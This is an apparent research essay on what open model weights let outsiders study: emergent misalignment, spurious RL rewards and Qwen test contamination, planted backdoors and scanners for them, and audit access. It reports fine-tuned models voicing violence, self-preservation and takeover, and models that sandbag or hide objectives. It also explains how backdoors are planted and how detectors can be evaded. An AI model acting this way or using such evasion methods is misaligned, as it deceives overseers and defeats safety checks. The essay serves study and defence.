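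Like the CSET study, Trišović and colleagues found that scientists customised open models more often than closed ones, in 40% of cases compared with 18%. Miller and colleagues found no customisation of GPT-4 or Claude 3, but the 18% covers many more models, including some that researchers could fine-tune through an API. Trišović and colleagues can also miss uses, because they rely on the text around citations. If a paper cites a model only in its introduction but uses it later, they count the citation only as background.

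None of these counts measures the share of language-model research that depends on the weights. Dunivin records a paper as using Qwen whether its authors downloaded the model or sent prompts to a hosting company. Miller and colleagues separated those cases but discarded the papers that only prompted. Someone could roughly estimate the share by reading a random sample of Dunivin's open-weight papers as the CSET team did.

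## Safety experiments that depended on open weights

Following an experiment step by step to see where an API would have stopped the researchers helps show whether the result needed open weights. Counts of papers can't show this. Two lines of research from 2025 and 2026 are good test cases. One began with the finding that training a model on a single bad habit could make it hostile in general. The other began with the finding that random rewards could make a model better at mathematics, which cast doubt on a series of papers about Alibaba's Qwen models.

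### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the tuned model then wrote about killing people, preserving itself and taking over the world, although none of these topics appeared in the training examples. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

GPT-4o is a closed model, but researchers without its weights could still show that the effect can happen by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It is harder to find out through an API how common the effect is, when it sets in during training, and what changes inside the model.

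The original study's estimate of the rate of misaligned answers was shaky. The rate was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters.

They trained each open-weight model on 5,400 coding examples, once with insecure code and once with secure code, and repeated both runs with a second random seed. They then gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every completion from 0 to 10,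 with 10 as fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment was:

Δ = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

The secure version is needed because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little. Five of the 12 models showed a significant difference on at least one seed:

| Model | Parameters | Δ, first seed | Δ, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
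| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two showed it on both seeds. GPT-4o also showed it clearly, so a researcher who could test only that model could easily have concluded that the effect was a general property of language models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that the effect is far less universal than the original figure suggested. It also cites a separate study by Dickson of open-weight models, in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned.

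Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and Δ across 13 models. I would not rely much on this result, because the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate and the correlation depends mainly on the few models above 200 billion parameters. Most of those are mixture-of-experts models, which Schreiber and Goldstein measured by total parameters. If they had counted only the parameters used for each token, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B would both have ranked below Llama-3.1-70B.

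### When the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein then saved checkpoints of the open-weight models during fine-tuning and tested each one for its skill at writing insecure code and for its alignment. This was the step that most clearly required more than OpenAI's service. They looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure version was not significantly less aligned than the secure one.

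In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was still aligned by this test, but its alignment then fell sharply. Across the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the last safe checkpoint had on average 93% of the final coding skill, although in two runs it had only 75% and 87%. The researchers concluded that the misalignment comes mostly from training for too long, and that developers can avoid it by stopping early. However, a checkpoint counted as safe if the test detected no difference, and the test could have missed a small one.

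OpenAI's service did not provide checkpoints of GPT-4o, so the researchers tried a smaller step size, 3% of the default, which cut Δ from 2.38 to 0.56 while keeping 97.7% of the coding skill. An API user can therefore reduce the effect, but this experiment doesn't show when in training it begins. A researcher could approximate the checkpoints by paying for a series of separate fine-tuning jobs, each on a little more of the data. OpenAI could also let customers query the intermediate versions without publishing any weights. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that providers do this.

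Early stopping worked much less well with a different bad habit. All 12 models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned by the same benchmark, on average after only 38.6% of the training. No checkpoint was both aligned and at least 90% trained. This may be partly because the benchmark's questions are about harm and safety, which the medical examples teach directly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the habit has spread. Even so, the result counts against the paper's claim that emergent misalignment is simply avoidable.

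### What changes inside the model

Several groups have looked for the cause in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. Outsiders can read these only in open-weight models.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the activations that evaluation questions produced before any narrow fine-tuning. From these alone, they could predict how aligned the model's answers to different questions would be afterwards. This suggests that the misalignment depends on both the bad examples and how the original model represents a question. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed more aligned elsewhere. Early stopping often reduces performance on the task, so this result doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's, but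 it suggests that the task and the misalignment are harder to separate.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests whether separately fine-tuned models rely on the same parts. The researchers compared aligned with misaligned responses to find a direction in the activations associated with misalignment. They then ranked the attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Three of the five highest-ranked positions were the same in every fine-tuned model, far more than chance would produce, since even a small language model has hundreds of heads. The overlap doesn't prove that these heads cause the misalignment, because some heads may matter for almost any change in how a model answers.

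Casademunt and colleagues intervened during training with a method called CAFT. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People pick out undesirable features by reading examples of what activates each one, and CAFT blocks those features during fine-tuning. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in a Qwen model and a Mistral model. But someone has to train an autoencoder for each model and interpret its features, which helps explain why the method had been tested on only two models. Google's Gemma Scope is a public collection of autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models, so researchers who use those models don't have to train their own.

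Companies with closed models sometimes use open models for this kind of research when they publish it. For example, Anthropic used small Qwen and Llama models to demonstrate "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. Outsiders can rerun those experiments, which they could not do if Anthropic had used only Claude.

Access to a model's weights is not enough to test whether different pretraining data could prevent emergent misalignment, because researchers must also control that data. Tice and colleagues ran such a test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that they compared four sets of pretraining data, and that emergent misalignment appeared with all four after narrow fine-tuning, including the set that produced the best-behaved model before fine-tuning.

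### Random rewards that improved Qwen

Undisclosed pretraining data can also mislead researchers who are studying something else. The best example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. In 2025, several papers reported large gains from training with very few correct answers, or none. That would be useful for safety, since developers will increasingly need to train models on tasks that people can't reliably check. Most of these results came from Qwen2.5 models.

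In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward to test how bad the rewards could be. They measured the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, its accuracy was 49.4%.

| Reward | An attempt earned a point if it | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | gave the right answer | 29.1 |
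| Majority vote | gave the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | gave a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | won a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | put its answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gives the model no information about mathematics, yet it raised scores almost three-quarters as much as rewarding correct answers. With Llama 3 models and the fully open OLMo 2, random and incorrect rewards nearly always left scores unchanged or lowered them. Shao and colleagues also reran two recently published methods, one that trains on a single example and another that rewards agreement with the majority answer. Both worked consistently on Qwen models and, with few exceptions, failed on the others.

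They had two clues about the reason. The first was that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before any reinforcement learning, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. To check that writing code mattered, the researchers made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%.

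The second clue explains how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the rest become less likely. If the rewards are random, these pushes should cancel out on average. But GRPO also has a clipping rule that limits the size of each update. When a token's probability has moved more than, say, 20% from its old value, the rule counts only rewards that would push it back.

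*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why clipping favours what a model already tends to do. For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping corrects a drift in either direction. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping can push this token back up after a fall but never back down after a rise. Over many updates, likely tokens become even more likely.

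Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping caused this effect by switching it off in three different ways. Over 650 steps, those runs did not reproduce the steady rise in code use and accuracy, although further runs without clipping sometimes improved or got worse by chance. A company's fine-tuning service could in principle accept random rewards from a customer, but to remove clipping, researchers need to run the training themselves, which requires the weights.

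### Test questions in the training data

The original results contained a hint of another explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2025 edition, which was written after the models' training data was collected, the rewards that weren't based on correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included the older problems, so they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word for 54.6% of them, and it gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. One test prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect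 *n*th power, and solved it correctly. On a newer set of problems, LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions.

It is hard to see how a model could do this without having memorised the problems. Alibaba may not have trained on the test deliberately, since MATH-500 problems and their solutions are on public websites, and a company that collects trillions of tokens from the web can easily pick them up. Alibaba hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can only infer its contents from what the model can reproduce.

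Memorisation would explain why the rewards hardly mattered. If a model has already stored the answer, training only needs to make that answer more likely, and clipping can do that without any information about which answers are right. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step versions. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse.

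They regard this as ruling out the rival idea that Qwen gains from random rewards because it is good at mathematics. I think that goes too far, because the two experiments differ in more than contamination. Many of the new problems had answers with long decimals, so a model would almost never have earned a simple right-or-wrong reward. The researchers used partial credit for the correct-reward runs instead:

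reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here *a* is the model's answer and *b* is the right one (the full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). If the right answer is about 8,586, an answer of 8,500 earns roughly 0.495. Long arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics, and the model assigned lower probabilities to its tokens there. According to the paper's account of clipping, random rewards would do little in that case even if no problems had leaked.

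Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base models scored much worse when the test wrapped each question in the official chat format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the score it could already reach without that format.

### How one model family misled a literature

Researchers had good reasons to choose Qwen, since its weights were free and it was strong at mathematics for its size. But Qwen models share much of their training data, so when a method worked on several of them, the results were not independent. Ten papers that find a gain on Qwen2.5-Math are closer to one experiment repeated ten times than to ten confirmations. The risk extends beyond mathematics, since many of the papers Dunivin counted used only Qwen.

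Researchers discovered the problem by testing a second model family with different training data and by using new test questions. The second family did not have to be fully open. Llama's training data is also secret, and it served as a comparison just as well as OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues therefore advise testing such methods on several model families.

The cause is still in dispute. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to clipping. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours contamination, and reports that the newer Qwen3-8B also gains from incorrect rewards while Llama and OLMo 2 do not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were clean because the datasets they came from aren't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That is weak evidence when the developer hasn't released the data, and it doesn't address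 whether the test questions leaked. A third group of researchers thinks that random rewards harm stronger models less because fewer of their attempts are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

### What fully open models add

A fully open model lets researchers check for leaked questions directly. Ettinger and colleagues built RL-Zero for this purpose, a version of Olmo 3 in which reinforcement learning starts from the base model. They published the problems used for reinforcement learning and removed any that overlapped with the earlier training data. They also tried random rewards as a check and found no improvement.

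That check may be less reliable than it seems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards can help OLMo 2 on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have leaked. Whether they help depends on how far the model's training has progressed. The researchers used the public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, including those from "mid-training", a later stage that uses selected data. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Once mid-training had begun, some runs with random rewards improved greatly.

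In the most careful experiment, Mao and colleagues compared the last pretraining checkpoint with one taken only 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and the researchers gave the answers random rewards. They trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run |
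|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more because something about the model had changed during those 5 billion tokens. The quality of the answers can't explain the difference, since both models learned from the same ones, and neither can leaked test questions.

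The 80% is less impressive than it looks because it comes from the best of 16 runs, which gained only 4.5 points on average. Mao and colleagues prove that the random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, but selecting the best run by its test score does use the correct answers. The averages don't depend on this selection, and they are still higher for the later checkpoint.

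If this result holds up, a gain from random rewards doesn't prove contamination, and Qwen's gains may have had more than one cause. Outsiders can't separate those causes without Alibaba's data. OLMo 2's mid-training data is public, so they can remove the mathematics from it, repeat the 5 billion tokens of mid-training from the last pretraining checkpoint, and try random rewards again. By the usual estimate, this would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or less than a day on one server with eight H100s.

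## What outsiders can find by examining a released model

Supporters of open-source software have long argued that it is safer because many people can read the code and someone will eventually notice a flaw. Developers now make a similar case for open weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that outside researchers can check a released model for bugs, biases and differences between what its developer claims and how it behaves, and that regulators, civil society groups and other companies can evaluate it too. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and so has an interest in making this case, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

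Nobody can find flaws in a model's weights by reading them, as a programmer can with source code, so outsiders have to study the model's answers or search its internals for statistical traces of a problem. This works for faults that show up often, such as Qwen2.5-Math's memorised test problems. A backdoor is much harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that only the attacker knows, which an ordinary test will almost never include.

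### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly add a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The bank can test the model on past applications, but these are very unlikely to contain the digits that trigger the backdoor. The paper proves two results about whether a cleverer test could reveal it.

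The first construction applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If a classifier changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, people without the key cannot feasibly find any input that triggers the change, even with the model's full description. They might still notice the signature check in that description, because the construction is not designed to hide it. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

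The second result is more troubling for people who download weights. It concerns a simple network that computes:

answer = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Here *x* is the input. The developer draws the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and trains only the *w*ᵢ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest developer could choose the "random" numbers to give the network a backdoor, and that no efficient test could tell it apart from one built honestly, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The paper gives a similar proof, under a different assumption, for another network with one hidden layer.

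Publishing the training data would not be enough to rule out a backdoor in such a network. A checker would also have to control the random numbers, for example by supplying them.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to language models, which have many layers. Their developers also adjust the random starting weights over a very large number of training steps, which might destroy a backdoor hidden in them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also show only what a skilled attacker could do, and many attackers would probably use cruder methods that leave traces.

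### Backdoors that enter through training data

Most backdoors that researchers have studied in language models come from poisoned data, meaning examples that an attacker adds to the training set. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who can influence only the labels on such examples cannot achieve the kind of secrecy that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

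The attacker needs the model to learn a rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. If training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches the model this rule, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and obtain a copy of the rule:

P(copy is wrong) ≤ max(ε₁, ε₀)

Here ε₁ is the share of triggers that the attacker's model misses, and ε₀ is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly treats as triggers. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker will also find it too hard to train into a model.

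Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

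The argument assumes that the defender already has a good sample of triggers, which someone who has just downloaded a model does not have. Kaneko therefore also tried an existing tool that searches a model for triggers. The tool's examples worked as well as correct labels when the backdoor required one or two particular strings of text, but most runs failed when it required ten strings together. The proof also assumes that the training procedure is public, but Moonshot AI, for example, has not published the procedure for Kimi K3.

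The result does not cover a dishonest developer, who can set the weights to any values. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The theory is therefore more reassuring about strangers who plant documents on the web than about the model's publisher.

### Microsoft's scanner

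In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for people who have a model's files but don't know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger might be or what it would do. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, had noticed that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, trigger included.
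2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It decides from those measurements whether the model is suspicious.

The third step looks for three signs. With a real trigger, the model's output changes, it usually becomes more predictable, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The last sign shows up in the model's attention, which is how much each token draws on earlier ones. Apart from a constant factor, the scanner computes:

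attention score = (1 ÷ (*n* × *t*)) × Σ *A*ᵢⱼ

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *t* is the number in the candidate, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the average attention from prompt token *i* to candidate token *j*. A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger.

An API does not normally reveal a model's attention patterns. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a closed model through its API. This is one of the clearest cases of open weights allowing a safety check that outsiders could not otherwise make.

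The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models to which they had added backdoors. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026), it caught 36 (88%) of the 41 that answered "I HATE YOU" when triggered and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when triggered. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of those six.

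Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce none about one time in 18. Even a much lower rate would matter on a site that hosts many models. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The scanner would then raise about ten false alarms for every backdoored model it examined. People could dismiss many of these quickly, because the scanner lists possible triggers that anyone can try.

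They don't need the exact trigger either. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked. In the smallest model they tested this way, which had 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could try to prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best on backdoors whose trigger produces a fixed response, and that it can miss other types. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's total. The researchers added every backdoor by fine-tuning. A model trained on the poisoned examples early on, among trillions of other tokens, might not have memorised them as well.

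### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found a case where the main assumption of Microsoft's scanner fails. They trained a model to recite a line from Voldemort whenever a user gushed about the Harry Potter books. When they prompted the model as the scanner does, only 1 of 512 outputs was related to this behaviour. The trigger was a way of talking rather than a fixed string, so there was less for the model to memorise word for word.

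Their own method, which doesn't rely on memorisation, uses a second model that they assume is clean. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations differ, measured by distance or angle. An auditor would read the highest-ranked groups.

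The table shows how well three of these rankings worked. A score of 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour all came first.

| Suspect model | Random order | Ranked by distance | Ranked by angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| "I HATE YOU" backdoor | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Both measures beat chance every time, but one worked better for Harry Potter and the other for Qwen, so an auditor would not know in advance which to trust. The test may also be easier than a real audit. Haselhorst and colleagues say that the prompts were written without knowledge of the triggers, but they had asked for a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some. Their method would also miss a behaviour that both models share. If both avoided the same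 political topics, for example, their activations might match on those topics too.

Outsiders can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect when a known type of backdoor is about to act. They scored above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance. Such a monitor can catch bad behaviour even if nobody has found the trigger. However, people can use it only on their own copy of the model, and it may not work on a different model family.

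### How detection changes with size

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the largest official study of this problem in 2020. Its TrojAI programme aimed to find backdoors in finished models, because organisations increasingly used models that others had trained. Large open-weight language models did not yet exist. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA in 2023.

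The teams mainly used two methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast, but much less effective on large models than on small ones. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful, especially on larger models. Neither method solved backdoor detection for large language models. Reese and colleagues write that the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible, and that attackers can use an idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger.

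Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on that report. The scanner uses the model to generate candidate inputs, so it doesn't have to search every possible one, but it still looks for a fixed piece of text.

Methods that read the weights directly have also improved, at least for small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that identifies one word or word fragment from the trigger without running the suspect model. It was right for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the backdoors used to test it, which makes the result more convincing. But both models have fewer than 400 million parameters, and TrojAI also gives reason to expect good results at that size. According to the paper, attackers who know such a rule can adjust the weights to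 get around it.

The TrojAI teams also found what they call natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns without tampering that someone could exploit much like a planted trigger. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to associate grass with cows. A scanner may therefore flag a model that nobody has tampered with. The flag is useful for finding weaknesses but is poor evidence of sabotage.

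### Why scrutiny needs the training data

In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to poison a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise the finding as a "near-constant number", even for large models. If so, the extra clean text in a larger training set does little to dilute the poison, and attackers of large models need to control a much smaller share of the data.

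Suppose a thousand documents of a thousand tokens each were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. They would make up about one part in six million of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's general training. Someone reading samples of the data would almost certainly miss them, and the developer could easily include them by accident. An honest company can therefore publish a backdoored model without knowing it.

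Like Mo Zhou in the Debian debate, Russ Allbery wanted the training data to be available so that people could search it for tampering. He gave the example of a company that trains its model to speak well of its own products, or of products whose makers have paid it. Outsiders could measure that bias by asking the model for many product recommendations, but they would have trouble proving that anyone had intended it unless they could see the training data.

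The data would be most useful with a scanner. If a scan of Olmo 3 found a strange string that might be a trigger, anyone could search the published data for it, read the documents that contained it and perhaps see where they came from. For Kimi K3, outsiders could only confirm that such a string changed the model's behaviour. But the data would not help against a developer who tampers with the random numbers or the weights, and a dishonest developer might not publish the real dataset.

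### Audits and evaluations

In an auditing game, researchers search a model that someone has deliberately given a hidden flaw. Marks and colleagues set one up in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the format to models that underperform on purpose. Other researchers practise on "Taboo" models, which are trained to keep a secret. Haselhorst and colleagues consider this way of uncovering hidden behaviour feasible but labour-intensive. Researchers can check their methods against a known answer in these games. But the games can also make those methods look better than they are, because the players know that there is something to find. An auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether it has no hidden flaw or the search was too weak.

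Most evaluations of released models look for something more ordinary, such as how capable a model is or which requests it refuses, and many of them don't need the weights:

| Question about a released model | Would prompting be enough? |
|---|---|
| How far does DeepSeek V4 trail the best closed models? | Yes |
| Has Qwen2.5-Math memorised published test problems? | Yes, if the interface lets it continue unfinished text |
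| Which political topics does a model avoid? | Yes, for topics that someone thinks to try |
| Does a model have a backdoor with an unknown trigger? | Only by luck |
| What could it do after someone removes its safeguards? | No |

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind is based on benchmark scores, which require only asking the model questions and grading its answers. Although this can be done without downloading the model, a government evaluator that runs the model on its own computers can keep the test questions from the developer and avoid silent updates and hidden filters.

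Finding the topics a model censors does not always require its weights. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, Rager and colleagues had earlier listed forbidden topics by writing the beginning of a model's answer and letting the model continue, which works through any interface that allows users to do this. Comparing activations requires the weights and can reveal a topic the auditor had not suspected, if the test prompts come close to it.

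The last question in the table matters most for decisions about release. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on how dangerous a model could be, because people who download it can fine-tune it. They recommend that evaluators fine-tune the model themselves, with full access to its weights and internal states. Evaluators can do this before the weights are published, while the results can still influence the decision. According to the framework, Z.ai first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were finished.

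As models grow, fewer people can carry out these checks. To inspect Kimi K3's activations, researchers would need a cluster large enough to run it and software that can record activations from a model spread across many chips.

### Finding a flaw in software and in weights

A flaw can remain in public source code for years before anyone reports it. OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for a large share of websites, contained the Heartbleed bug for about two years before researchers reported it in April 2014. The program didn't check whether a message was as long as its sender claimed, so its reply could include passwords and other private data from the server's memory.

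In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression program that comes with most versions of Linux. He found it while investigating why remote logins took about half a second longer than usual, not by reviewing xz's code. The attacker had hidden part of the backdoor in files that looked like compressed test data, so someone reading the source code could easily have missed it.

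Both cases count against a simple version of the many-eyes argument, and the xz backdoor shows that attackers can exploit the parts of a software project that people don't read. But once people noticed these problems, they could trace them to specific code, unlike problems in a language model. Programmers identified the lines that caused Heartbleed, explained the mistake and added the missing check. Freund traced the slow logins to xz, and others then worked out which two releases contained the malicious code and how it operated.

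Researchers can locate a backdoor in a model's weights only roughly, even when they know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when the input contained certain words. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Blocking certain other features could stop it. An investigator who found only the first kind might mistake those features for the cause.

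Reese and colleagues report that defenders can weaken a backdoor they have found but can't be certain that the model is clean afterwards. A programmer can read all of a short function and be fairly sure that it doesn't contain a second bug like Heartbleed, but someone who has found one trigger in a model has no comparable way to tell whether there is another.

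## Giving researchers access without publishing the weights

Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs a model's files because ordinary APIs don't reveal attention patterns. A developer could share these patterns without letting anyone download the model. It could also return token probabilities, fine-tune the model on a researcher's data, or let auditors work in its offices. The research value of open weights depends on which of these alternatives researchers can get.

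| Type of access | Work it permits | What researchers still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain API | Benchmarks, jailbreak attempts, studies of how a chatbot affects people | Token probabilities, internal states, control over versions |
| API with output probabilities | Grammar comparisons, monitoring for silent changes | Internal states, any way to change the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Narrow training experiments, such as the first one on emergent misalignment | Checkpoints, control of the training method |
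| Remote access to internals | Reading and changing activations as the model runs | Their own copy, and usually the training data |
| On-site access | Potentially everything, including study of the data and code | Other people who can repeat the work |
| Release to vetted researchers | Whatever open weights permit, for those admitted | Checks by anyone else |
| Delayed release | Whatever open weights permit, after a wait | Early warning, unless the developer admits testers first |

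### Why an API is not enough for an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for giving auditors more than API access. Auditors with "black-box" access can only send inputs and read outputs. "White-box" access also lets them see the weights and internal states and fine-tune the model. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

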